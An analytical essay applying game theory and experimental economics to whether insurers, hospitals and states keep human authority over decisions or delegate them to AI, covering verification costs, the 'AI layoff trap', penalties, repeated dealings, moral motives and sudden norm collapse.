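If each insurer gains by delegating whatever the others do, it is odd that any still keep human authority. Sanctions or conscience may hold them back. Or delegating may not pay yet, because AI review is still too expensive or makes too many costly mistakes. In that case the private gain from delegating, *g*, is negative, and each insurer will delegate when its own *g* rises above zero. The pace of change then depends on how fast AI systems become cheaper and more capable, and on how much insurers differ.

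Such a change can look sudden. Suppose that AI review of a disputed claim costs $1,600, including the expected cost of its errors, and that this figure halves every year. Suppose also that a doctor's review costs between $100 and $200, depending on the insurer, with insurers spread evenly over that range. After three years AI review costs $200, and no insurer has delegated. During the fourth year its cost falls to $100, and every insurer delegates. Each insurer considers only its own costs, but an observer who sees three years without delegation and then a complete switch might look for a tipping point.

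If the cost of AI review had stayed at $150, half the insurers would have delegated and the other half would have kept their doctors indefinitely. In a tipping model, by contrast, once the group has passed its threshold, the rest delegate even if AI doesn't improve. If the cost had fallen by $10 a year instead of halving, the shift from no delegation to complete delegation would have taken ten years.

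### Who checks the AI's work?

Keeping a decision with a person often means having that person check what an AI system proposes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats this checking as a prisoner's dilemma among the users of AI systems. Each user can verify the output when the stakes call for it, or delegate by accepting it by default and get more done. Each user benefits when other people's work is reliable but saves effort by not checking their own. Hila ranks the payoffs from best to worst: delegating while the other verifies, both verifying, both delegating, and verifying alone. The insurers' payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 follow the same order.

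In Hila's account, disclosure rules are a coordination game for a small team with a shared aim. The members do best if they all say when they have used AI and record where their material came from, and mismatched standards hurt them. Competing firms don't have a shared aim, and an insurer whose doctors give only nominal sign-off has good reason to hide the fact, whatever its rivals disclose. Without enforcement, firms therefore can't be relied on to honour an agreement to disclose who makes each decision, just as they couldn't sustain one to leave the decisions with people.

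Hila also describes "delegation lock-in", in which careful users start to delegate because the majority already has and they can't keep up. Hila explains this by critical mass, which sits uneasily with a prisoner's dilemma, where careful users would gain by delegating even if nobody else did. The tension is visible in Hila's formula for the benefit of delegating when *n* people do it:

benefit = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

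where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take and *r* the advantage of doing what others do. The term *rn* belongs to a coordination game. Whether users face a dilemma depends on whether delegating beats verifying when *n* is close to zero, and Hila's model is conceptual, with no data that would settle this.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason why checking might lapse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

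*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* the time before a mistake shows itself, and *S* the reviewers' stock of experience. A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person, and verifies the result only when verification fits its budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to verify go out unchecked. A wrongly refused treatment whose consequences take years to appear would be one of them.

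Much of the damage from unchecked work falls on others. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work passes every test the firm applies and still fails to do what people wanted. They measure it as (1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*)*A*, where *A* is the amount of work AI does, *v* is the share that people verify, and *τ* is how closely the AI's behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1. If AI does 100 units of work, *τ* is 0.9 and people verify 60% of the work, the damage is 4 units. If the amount of work then doubles and the verified share halves, the damage rises to 14 units. A firm will verify too little if it bears only part of this damage, and won't verify at all if it bears none.

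They conclude that the present "human in the loop" arrangement is unstable, for reasons beyond the simple dilemma. Reviewers gain experience by doing routine work when they are young. As firms automate that work, fewer people acquire the experience, *S* falls, and verification becomes more expensive for every firm that hires from the same pool. One firm's delegation thus makes keeping less attractive to the others. Tipping models need this kind of reinforcement, which is absent when payoff lines are parallel. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes automation cheaper.

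These feedbacks are probably slow. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate. If it fades by 10% a year and automation halves the amount of practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles, but the first half of the decline in experience takes about seven years. The equations determine the direction of the effect but not its size. They also allow for a remedy, since simulated practice can replace some of the routine work that used to train people.

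### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents the most fully developed model of firms that automate against their collective interest. It starts from the observation that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the laid-off workers then spend less, and every firm in the industry shares that loss.

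The model has *N* identical firms, each with *L* tasks. A person does a task for a wage *w*, and AI does it for *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses the share *α* of its tasks to automate. Later tasks are harder to automate than earlier ones, and a parameter *k* sets how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product, and a laid-off worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* in sales. A firm's profit is

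Π₀ + *L*(*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − ½*kα*²),

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and *ᾱ* is the average share automated across the industry.

A firm that automates one more task raises the industry total by one task but the industry average by only 1/*N* of that. Since the firms divide the industry's revenue equally, it loses *ℓ*/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It goes on automating until the saving from one more task no longer covers its own lost sales and the growing difficulty, which happens at

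*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

This formula doesn't include rivals' choices, so the firm's best response stays the same when they automate, even though its profit falls. This rate is therefore a dominant strategy. Firms that chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit would take the whole loss into account and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay, and *k* equals the wage. Then *s* is 0.70 of a wage and *ℓ* is 0.35. With ten firms, each automates 66.5% of its tasks, and this share approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. The best common rate is 35%. A monopolist would choose the same rate because it bears the whole loss.

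Owners gain little from the excess automation. At the 35% rate, a firm's profit per task is about 6% of a wage higher than if nobody had automated. The gain falls to about 1% at 66.5% and to zero at 70%, so an industry with many firms replaces most of its workers and ends up with the profits it started with. Workers' income falls by about a quarter at the 35% rate and by almost half at 66.5%. Still, if one of the ten firms went back to 35% by itself, it would lose about 5% of a wage per task.

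If every task is equally easy to automate (*k* = 0), firms automate everything or nothing. With ten firms and the same spending habits, the whole industry switches from nothing to everything once the cost of AI falls below 96.5% of the wage. The switch is as abrupt as a tipping point, even though no firm's decision influences another's. If AI costs 80% of the wage, this is an exact prisoner's dilemma, because automating each task saves 0.20 of a wage but reduces total sales by 0.35. If AI costs only 30% of the wage, the saving exceeds the lost sales and all owners profit from complete automation. Cheaper AI can therefore end the dilemma among firms, though workers in this version lose 70% of their income.

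### Why talking doesn't help, and what might

In a coordination game, firms stuck in the worse equilibrium may be able to reach the better one just by talking. Schelling separated such cases from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or a central decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put the layoff trap in the second group. Every firm in their model understands where automation leads, but automating remains its most profitable choice even if the firms promise to hold back.

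They give further reasons why a private agreement would fail. The damage is spread thinly over many firms, and rivals can't see how much a firm has automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a firm that broke the agreement wouldn't undo the harm. An agreement that covers only part of the industry helps somewhat, but its members still ignore the losses of the firms outside it.

They test six policies, including such agreements. Applying their formulas to the ten-firm example gives these results:

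| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Best common rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 65% | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Binding agreement among five of the ten firms | 52.5% for members, 66.5% for others | 35% |
| Tax of 31.5% of a wage on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

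A basic income adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever a firm chooses, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. Retraining halves the gap, mostly by making automation less harmful. Sharing profits with workers returns some of the lost spending to the industry, but only the part that workers spend there, and no firm would do it voluntarily. Only the tax on automation closes the gap, by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy only by its effect on this gap, and they acknowledge that a tax in one country might push automation abroad.

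### From jobs to authority

A firm can automate jobs without giving up human authority over decisions, and it can also delegate those decisions without cutting jobs. An insurer could automate its whole back office but have a doctor decide every refusal, or let software settle the claims while keeping every doctor on its payroll. So the figures of 66.5% and 35% don't show how many decisions firms will delegate, and a tax on automated tasks might not protect the human-authority norm.

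The reasoning about shared harm carries over more easily. Suppose each delegated decision saves an insurer 1 unit and does 5 units of damage to something the whole industry relies on, such as public trust in health plans. With four insurers, each bears 1.25 of the damage from its own decision, which is more than it saves, so it leaves the decision to a human. With ten, each bears only 0.5, so it delegates, and when all ten do so, each ends up 4 worse off per decision. Whether delegating a real decision saves anything has to be measured. If it does, then as in the layoff model, more competitors make restraint harder, promises don't bind, and a charge for each delegated decision could restore restraint.

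The argument holds only if the damage falls on the firms themselves. In the layoff model it always does, because workers who lose their wages buy less from the firms. But the harm from delegated authority may fall mostly on patients whose insurers wrongly refuse them treatment, or on citizens who slowly lose influence over institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Insurers might then all be better off if all of them delegated. If so, they would face no dilemma among themselves and have no reason to want a norm of restraint, although the public would have good reason to want one.

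It also requires that rivals' choices leave each firm's best action unchanged. This condition fails for hospital software that works only with other software. It also fails in an extension of the layoff model where AI raises a firm's output as well as cutting its costs, because the firm then gains market share by an amount that depends on what its rivals produce. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find even more excess automation in this case, but a firm's best rate of automation now depends on its rivals' choices.

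The model has a single round, in which identical firms choose simultaneously. It gives the level of automation they reach but not the path to it, so it can't be used to forecast whether the change would be gradual or abrupt. The assumption that firms are the same size also matters. An insurer with half the market would bear about half of any damage to public trust, so it might hold back even if others didn't, for the same reason that a large association would.

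Firms in a single round also can't reward a rival for restraint or retaliate when it delegates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated rounds would help much, because automation is hard to reverse and hard for rivals to see. Human authority is easier to restore. An insurer that still employs its doctors can give them back the final say by changing a procedure, so retaliation could restore the norm. But nominal sign-off hides delegation from rivals, who then can't retaliate against it.

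## What can hold up a norm that costs each actor something?

People keep many norms that we would expect not to last long, because each person gains by breaking them whatever others do. A norm against delegating has the same structure if delegating gives each insurer one point more whatever its rivals do. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) lists recycling, refusing bribes, picking up after one's dog and stepping outside a party to smoke as examples. Each is a burden on the person who does it but benefits others, and in many countries people are surprised and disapproving when someone doesn't bother.

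So the payoff table must leave something out. An insurer may fear that others will punish it for delegating, or expect to face the same rivals again next year. The people who run it may dislike getting ahead of rivals who show more restraint, or may think that delegating is wrong. Any of these can sustain the norm even though the private gain from breaking it stays the same.

### Penalties from others

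The private gain from delegating, *g*, is 1 in the insurers' prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an insurer that delegates also pays a penalty, perhaps in lost customers or a damaged reputation, and that this penalty is proportional to the share *x* of its rivals that keep. If *p* is the penalty when all of them keep, the insurer loses *p*·*x* by delegating. It therefore keeps if

*p*·*x* ≥ *g*.

With *p* = 2, the threshold is one half. Subtracting the penalty from the two insurers' payoffs gives a new table:

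| Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps, A now gets 3 by keeping and 2 by delegating. If B delegates, A still gets 0 by keeping and 1 by delegating. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both keep and another where both delegate. In a larger market, an insurer earns 3*x* by keeping and 1 + *x* by delegating, so the once parallel payoff lines now cross at *x* = 1/2.

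The material game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because AI review saves as much as before. But the insurers also face the penalty, so their beliefs about each other matter again, and a committed minority can again make a difference.

Bicchieri attributes this change of game to social norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, she starts from a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Her norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then exploiting a cooperative partner, then being exploited. A penalty of 2 doesn't fully produce this ranking, because exploiting a keeper still has a higher payoff than mutual delegation. A penalty of 3.5 would, and it would lower the threshold to two sevenths.

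The penalty has to grow with the number of keepers to have this effect. A fine that stays the same however many insurers delegate makes keeping the norm the dominant strategy if it is larger than *g*, and otherwise leaves delegating dominant. But when there is also a social penalty, a small fixed fine *f* can help by lowering the threshold to (*g* − *f*)/*p*. A fine of 0.5, too small to work alone, would lower it from one half to one quarter.

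There are reasons to expect social penalties to grow in this way. Keepers are the most likely to complain about delegators, and a dissatisfied customer can switch to an insurer that keeps only if one exists. Economists have built similar assumptions into models of other norms. In *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (1999), Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull assume that people feel the norm of living off one's own work more intensely when more of the population follows it. Their earlier paper, *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (1996), shows that such a norm can produce several equilibria. George Akerlof's *A theory of social custom, of which unemployment may be one consequence* argues that a custom that is costly to each individual can persist without erosion if people who disobey it lose their reputation. His example is employers who pay a "fair" wage when they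 could hire for less.

A norm that penalises only delegators can be sturdier than a convention with the same values of *g* and *p*. In the blue and green experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, anyone who failed to match paid the penalty, including people who kept the old colour. With *g* = 1 and *p* = 2, a quarter of the group would have had to switch before the rest wanted to follow. When only delegators are penalised, with the same values, more than half must delegate before the others want to.

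But someone has to impose the penalty, which often takes time or money, and a selfish insurer would rather leave the job to its rivals. People still punish each other in the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Reuben and Riedl on contributions to a shared fund. Without punishment, every group drifted towards contributing nothing, but when members could punish each other, groups enforced various contribution rules, and some groups contributed as much as they could. Customers who change insurers for their own benefit also impose a penalty, without anyone organising it.

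The penalty also depends on detection. Bicchieri distinguishes people who follow a norm because they accept that others may rightly expect it from people who follow it only to avoid punishment. The second group will break the norm when they can hide it, so people can cheat a good deal in private even when a norm has wide public support. If nominal sign-off hid four fifths of all delegation, the expected penalty with *p* = 2 could not exceed 0.4, and a selfish insurer would delegate even if all its rivals kept the norm.

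### Repeated dealings

Rivals who meet every year can punish a delegator without outside help, by delegating themselves. The simplest such plan is a trigger strategy, in which an insurer keeps until the other delegates, then delegates forever. Whether the threat works depends on how much an insurer cares about the future. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one point next year. *δ* is lower if the insurer is impatient or if the rivals may not meet again.

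If both insurers use the trigger strategy, each gets 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. An insurer that delegates gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/3. An insurer that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's would therefore keep the norm.

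This condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that the rival notices at once. If the rival takes *k* years to notice, the delegator gets 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 1/3. *δ* must then be at least 0.76 for a four-year delay and about 0.9 for a ten-year delay.

Repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, even between patient rivals. Suppose *δ* is 0.6 and each insurer chooses between the trigger strategy and always delegating. Over time, two insurers using the trigger strategy get 7.5 each, and two that always delegate get 2.5 each. If only one uses the trigger strategy, it gets 1.5 and its rival gets 5.5. These payoffs form another stag hunt, in which the trigger strategy is worthwhile only if the rival is at least one-third likely to use it too.

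In a large market, the strategy would require every insurer to delegate in response to a single offender, and one false report could end restraint across the industry. For this reason, norms of cooperation may be easier to establish in close-knit groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that repeated encounters let people learn from each other's behaviour, and that late or disproportionate punishment is often hard to understand and therefore ineffective.

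### Dislike of unequal outcomes

People don't always need a threat to show restraint. In experiments with shared funds, many participants are conditional cooperators, who accept the cost of restraint only if enough others do. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) explain this in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* with a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which some people dislike inequality. The strength of that dislike is *α* when they are worse off than others and *β* when they are better off.

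Suppose the two insurers have owners who feel this way. A lone delegator gets 4 while the keeper gets 0. This 4-point gap lowers the delegating owner's satisfaction from 4 to 4 − 4*β* and the keeping owner's from 0 to −4*α*. If *α* and *β* are both one half, an owner whose rival keeps gets 3 by keeping and 2 by delegating. If the rival delegates, the owner gets −2 by keeping and 1 by delegating. The owner should therefore keep only if the chance that the rival keeps is at least three quarters.

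Berger and colleagues give the general formula for a game in which a contribution costs *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which two people share equally. Someone contributes if the chance that the other does so is at least

*q*\* = [2*c*(1 + *α*) − *b*] / [2*c*(*α* + *β*)].

The insurers' dilemma fits this formula with *c* = 4 and *b* = 6, if each insurer also receives 1 point whatever anyone does. An owner's threshold falls with dislike of being ahead and rises with dislike of being the only one to sacrifice. With *β* below one quarter, an owner would delegate even if certain that the rival would keep.

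The threshold also rises with the private cost. If *c* rose by half a point to 4.5, an owner with both strengths at one half would need a chance of five sixths rather than three quarters. The owner would lose more by keeping and would more strongly resent the prospect of doing so alone.

People's thresholds differ within a population, as Berger and colleagues illustrate with three behaviours. Switching off the lights in a public bathroom takes little effort, so most thresholds are low, and in their example the habit spreads to everyone once slightly more than 10% have adopted it. They put the tipping point at 50% for taking bottles to be recycled and at 90% for giving up flights. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they suggest how fragile an existing norm might be. A norm with a tipping point of 10% can survive until nine tenths of people have abandoned it, whereas one with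 a tipping point of 90% is in danger once a tenth have.

The same campaign can therefore have opposite effects in different places. Suppose 40 of 100 owner-run insurers keep, and a regulator publishes that figure. Some keepers had thought the number was higher and will stop, while some delegators had thought it was lower and will start keeping. If 15 stop and 5 start, the number of keepers falls to 30, and the next report will disappoint more of them. If 5 stop and 15 start, the number rises to 50 and may keep rising. If equal numbers stop and start, the total stays at 40.

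Disappointment is more likely when restraint demands more of people, because more of them have high thresholds. Berger and colleagues cite a field study in which two cafeterias told customers how many people bought coffee in reusable mugs. Mug use rose in the cafeteria where it had been fairly common and fell in the one where it had been rare. The result fits their model, although the two cafeterias may have differed in many other ways.

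Subsidies and taxes can lower thresholds directly, but they may also lead people to see restraint as something they do for money. Those people may then feel less obliged to show restraint, and their thresholds could end up higher than before once the payments stop. Berger and colleagues also cite research in which combining payments with an appeal to people's values seems to prevent this.

### Moral commitment

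A dislike of inequality can't explain why someone follows a costly norm when nobody else does, since that person ends up worse off than everyone else. Alger adds a moral motive, which she calls Kantian because a person who has it considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

Suppose ten doctors in a practice each decide whether to review difficult cases themselves or let an AI system decide them. A doctor who reviews them herself bears a cost *c* and adds a benefit *B* to the reputation of every doctor in the practice, including herself. With *N* doctors, this is a social dilemma if *NB* > *c* > *B*, because the group gains more than *c* from her choice but she gains less.

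Write *a* = 1 if a doctor keeps and *a* = 0 if she delegates, and let *x* be the share of her colleagues she expects to keep. In a social dilemma, Alger's utility function is

*u* = *x*(*N* − 1)*B* + *a*(*B* − *c*) − *γ*(1 − *a*)(*NB* − *c*) − *αc*·max{0, *a* − *x*} − *βc*·max{0, *x* − *a*}.

The first two terms are her material payoff. The third is her moral discomfort at delegating. If no doctor delegated, each would gain *NB* − *c*, and *γ* measures how much it troubles her to act in a way that would forfeit this gain if everyone did the same. The last two terms represent her dislike of sacrificing more than others and of sacrificing less.

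By keeping she gets *x*(*N* − 1)*B* + *B* − *c* − *αc*(1 − *x*). By delegating she gets *x*(*N* − 1)*B* − *γ*(*NB* − *c*) − *βcx*. The benefit from her colleagues' restraint is the same in both, so it cancels out, and she keeps if

*B* − *c* + *γ*(*NB* − *c*) − *αc*(1 − *x*) + *βcx* ≥ 0.

Solving for *x* gives her threshold:

*s*\* = [*c*(1 + *α*) − *B* − *γ*(*NB* − *c*)] / [*c*(*α* + *β*)].

If *N* = 10, *B* = 0.2, *c* = 1, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.5, then *NB* − *c* = 1 and the formula reduces to (1.1 − *γ*)/0.8.

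| Moral concern *γ* | Threshold *s*\* | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.125 | always delegates, since the threshold is above 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | keeps if at least 75% of her colleagues do, which means seven of the nine |
| 1.2 | −0.125 | always keeps |

So three doctors who face the same costs, and are equally sensitive to inequality, can be a committed delegator, a conditional cooperator and a committed keeper. Only the conditional cooperator, who has the middle value, takes part in any tipping. If the cost *c* rises by a tenth, her threshold rises from 75% to 89%, and she needs eight colleagues instead of seven.

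Her conscience also depends on what she believes about the benefits. If she came to believe that AI reviews served the practice so well that *NB* was less than *c*, the moral term would change sign, and delegating would become the right thing to do. In Alger's model, nobody then keeps reviewing regardless of what others do, although people who sufficiently dislike being ahead of others might continue as long as others did. Human review could therefore, in principle, continue after it stopped being worthwhile. But with the preferences of 95 people measured in an earlier experiment, it ends almost immediately. Only three would continue after learning that it was no longer worthwhile, and they would soon stop too.

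Those 95 people pose a problem for anyone who expects costly norms to tip. Alger calculated what they would do in a social dilemma with a cost of 1 and found few conditional cooperators among them. Most would either always contribute or never do so. There was a single equilibrium at each level of benefit she tried:

| Benefit *B* to each person from one contribution | Contributors, out of 95 |
|---|---|
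| 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.075 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
| 0.15 | 68 |

The number of contributors rises with the benefit, but there is no second equilibrium. Group size may be part of the explanation, because the moral term grows with *N*. With 95 people and a benefit of 0.1, someone with the same dislikes of inequality as the doctor would always contribute if *γ* was at least 0.14. Among ten doctors with a benefit of 0.2, *γ* had to be at least 1.1. People's consciences may not respond so strongly to group size.

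### Following a rule when nobody benefits

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, with 14,034 participants in all, to measure how many people obey a costly rule when they have almost no reason to. In the basic task, each person moved a circle across a screen with a red traffic light in its path. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. They read that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, and then that the rule was to wait for green. They were alone and anonymous, jumping the light harmed no one, and nobody would punish them for it.

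Between 55% and 70% of participants waited, giving up about half of what they could have earned. Compliance was at the lower end of that range when participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, so some of it was probably habit or inattention. But compliance was almost the same in a version with no traffic light, only a cross and a grey waiting area.

To find out how much this depended on other people, the researchers asked a separate group whether they would follow the rule at different levels of compliance by others. The share who said they would rose from 28.5% when they supposed that at most a fifth of the others complied to 56% when they supposed that more than four fifths did. About 20% said they would always follow the rule, 34% said they never would, and 31% said they would only if enough others did. The rest gave answers with no consistent pattern.

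These answers suggest that compliance with the norm is more likely to shift gradually than suddenly. If compliance rises evenly from 28.5% to 56% as more of the others comply, then by Granovetter's rule it settles at a single level, a little under 40%. Compliance in the actual task was higher than these answers imply, so the exact figure means little. Still, enough people ignored what others did to weaken any chain reaction.

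Participants complied less when they saw others break the rule, but seeing everyone obey made little difference. In groups of two or more peers, a single violator reduced compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six peers jumped the light, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw no peers.

*Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing someone break a rule affects people more when the violator belongs to their own group. The 7,033 participants each steered a circle down one of two branches of a path. The rule was to take the branch that paid 50 cents, although the other paid a dollar. Before choosing, each participant watched seven earlier ones. When all seven had obeyed, 60.2% followed the rule, and when one had broken it, 54.5% did. The researchers had also grouped people by whether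 they saw a photographed dress as blue and black or white and gold. A violator from the other group reduced compliance about as much as one from the participant's own group. If professional norms work the same way, doctors couldn't protect theirs merely by regarding the first firms to delegate as outsiders. The result might differ for a rule that had moral content and was connected with people's identity, since this one had neither feature.

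Gächter and colleagues also added the missing motives one at a time:

| Version of the traffic light task | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Nobody affected, no punishment | 55% |
| Jumping the light cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing them | 78% |

Under the weak punishment, jumping the light was still profitable on average, and compliance barely changed. The rule *p*·*x* ≥ *g* predicts this for people who obey only out of self-interest. Most of the compliance came from people who would have obeyed without the threat of punishment.

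Obeying a traffic light on a screen is very different from the decisions a hospital or an insurer faces. The participants were mostly American online workers, recruited between 2014 and 2018, who gave up about 50 cents by obeying. An insurer might give up millions, year after year, and can watch its rivals throughout. The experiments show that a costly rule can start with considerable support from conscience and expectation alone, but not how much of that support would survive a larger temptation.

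### Organisations that feel no guilt

Inequity aversion and moral commitment are largely irrelevant to companies, the actors who matter most here. A company has no conscience, and a shareholder in a large insurer may never know how it settles claims. Penalties and repeated dealings don't depend on conscience, so they can still hold up a norm among companies. Engert even argues in *Norms, Rationality, and Communication* that reputation can explain social norms without appealing to habit, conscience or altruism.

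Customers are the most obvious source of penalties for a firm. An employer that buys health insurance for its staff can leave an insurer that delegates, if it can tell which insurers delegate and has a better one to switch to. The threat of leaving weakens as fewer insurers keep the norm. If every insurer delegates, customers may be just as angry but have no better insurer to switch to.

Courts can produce a similar pattern. When a patient sues over a wrongful refusal, a court may compare the insurer's conduct with ordinary practice in the industry. An insurer that delegates to AI while nearly all others use doctors is then in a weaker position than one that follows common practice. Damages that don't depend on common practice work more like a fixed fine, and can deter an insurer from delegating whether it would be the first to do so or the last.

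The chance of being fined by a regulator may fall as more actors break the norm. Suppose a regulator of 100 insurers can pursue five offenders a year and fines each of them 4 points, while delegating saves an insurer 1 point. If 20 insurers delegate, each has a one in four chance of a fine, so the expected fine equals the gain. If 50 delegate, the chance is one in ten, and the gain exceeds the expected fine. With a fixed number of inspectors, the law therefore creates a threshold, because the fine deters delegation only while more than about 80% of insurers keep the norm. Funding more inspectors would lower that threshold.

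Employees' moral objections can restrain a firm even if its board cares only about profit, because they make delegating more expensive. Doctors who think it wrong to let software refuse treatment can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and an employer that wants them to sign whatever the software recommends may have to pay them more. But a firm that delegates also needs fewer doctors, so it gradually loses the people most likely to object.

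States have fewer of these supports. No higher court or regulator can reliably penalise them, and they have no customers to lose. They do have officials and voters with consciences, and they deal with the same governments for decades, which favours restraint if each can see what the others are doing. But the trigger strategy works only if a state that breaks the norm has future cooperation to lose. If a government believed that delegating first would win a war outright, the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter it.

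## Can a costly restraint norm also collapse suddenly?

The private gain from delegating, *g*, will probably rise as AI review gets cheaper and more accurate, and some insurers will gain more than others. Suppose penalties sustain the norm, so that an insurer keeps to it if the penalty for delegating, *p*·*x*, is at least *g*. The insurers with the most to gain will delegate first, and each departure lowers *x* and so reduces the penalty for the rest. Whether the norm then declines gradually or collapses suddenly depends on how much the insurers' gains differ.

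### A narrow market and a wide one

Suppose a large market has *p* = 2 and the insurers' gains are spread evenly over a range 1 wide, so if the average gain is 1, the gains run from 0.5 to 1.5. While everyone keeps, a delegator would face a penalty of 2, so nobody delegates until the largest gain reaches 2, which happens when the average gain reaches 1.5.

If AI then improves slightly and the average gain rises to 1.51, the 1% of insurers whose gains now exceed 2 will delegate. With 99% still keeping the norm, the penalty drops to 1.98, and 3% of insurers have gains above that. The share delegating then grows to 7%, 15%, 31%, 63% and finally 100%. A 0.01 rise in the average gain is therefore enough to end the norm, even without a committed minority to start the process.

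Reversing the improvement wouldn't restore the norm. Once nobody keeps it, delegators face no penalty, so an insurer goes back to human review only if delegating loses it money. The first insurers return when the average gain falls below 0.5. Their return creates a small penalty, which brings back others, until everyone keeps the norm again. Undoing the collapse takes a much larger change in conditions than the one that caused it, a property called hysteresis.

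Now suppose the gains are spread evenly over a range 5 wide, perhaps because the insurers handle very different kinds of claims. If the average gain *m* is 1, the gains run from −1.5 to 3.5, so some insurers would lose by delegating even without a penalty. Insurers keep if their gain is at most 2*x*, so the share that keeps is (2*x* − *m* + 2.5)/5. The market settles where this share equals *x*, so *x* = (2.5 − *m*)/3.

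| Average gain | Range 1 wide, if everyone kept before | Range 1 wide, if nobody kept before | Range 5 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | all keep | all keep | 7/10 keep |
| 1 | all keep | none keep | 1/2 keep |
| 1.5 | all keep | none keep | 1/3 keep |
| 2 | none keep | none keep | 1/6 keep |
| 2.5 | none keep | none keep | none keep |

The wide market has no hysteresis. If the average gain rises from 1 to 1.5, the share of insurers that have not delegated drops from a half to a third, and it recovers when the gain falls back to 1. But insurers in the wide market start delegating much earlier, and half of them have already done so at a point where the narrow market is still intact.

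### How many others follow each departure

The outcome in each market depends on how many insurers follow each one that leaves. When 1% of insurers leave, the penalty falls by 0.02. In the narrow market, 2% of insurers have gains within any interval of that length, so two insurers follow each one that leaves, four follow those two, and the chain grows until nobody is left. In the wide market, only 0.4% have gains within such an interval, so each departure leads directly to an average of 0.4 more, and the chain dies out.

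More generally, if the gains are spread evenly over a range of width *w*, each departure leads directly to *p*/*w* others. The norm can flip only if *p* is greater than *w*. The penalty must also depend on how many others comply, so a norm enforced by a fixed fine would not flip this way.

Penalties too weak to cause a flip still speed up the decline. In the wide market without a penalty, a one-point rise in the average gain makes a fifth of the insurers start delegating. With *p* = 2, there are more keepers to begin with, but the same rise makes a third of the insurers start delegating.

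Real gains would probably cluster around the average, as in a bell curve. With *p* = 2, a flip is then possible if the standard deviation is below about 0.8, so a costly norm can erode slowly for a long time and then collapse. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, 97% of insurers keep to the norm when the average gain is 1, 94% when it is 1.1 and 86% when it is 1.18. At 1.19 the norm collapses and only about 1% still keep to it. Insurers don't return in large numbers until the average falls below 0.82.

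### Fishing villages and shared rivers

Economists and ecologists have studied this pattern in communities that share a fishery, a forest or a river. *Contagious cooperation, temptation, and ecosystem collapse* (Richter, van Soest and Grasman, 2013) models a village whose members harvest a renewable resource, such as fish. Members have limited working time and may not hire outsiders. Cooperators take their fair share of the catch that would be best for the village, while defectors fish as much as is profitable for them personally. Cooperators sometimes persuade defectors they meet to hold back, but they also give in to temptation, more often when defectors earn much more than they do.

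These two forces balance when the share of cooperators is

1 − (*β*/*α*)(1 − *y*ᶜ/*y*ᴰ),

where *y*ᶜ and *y*ᴰ are the incomes of a cooperator and a defector, *α* is the strength of persuasion and *β* the strength of temptation. In the paper's main example, *β* is twice *α*. If cooperators earn 90% as much as defectors, 80% of the village cooperates. If they earn 75% as much, only half does.

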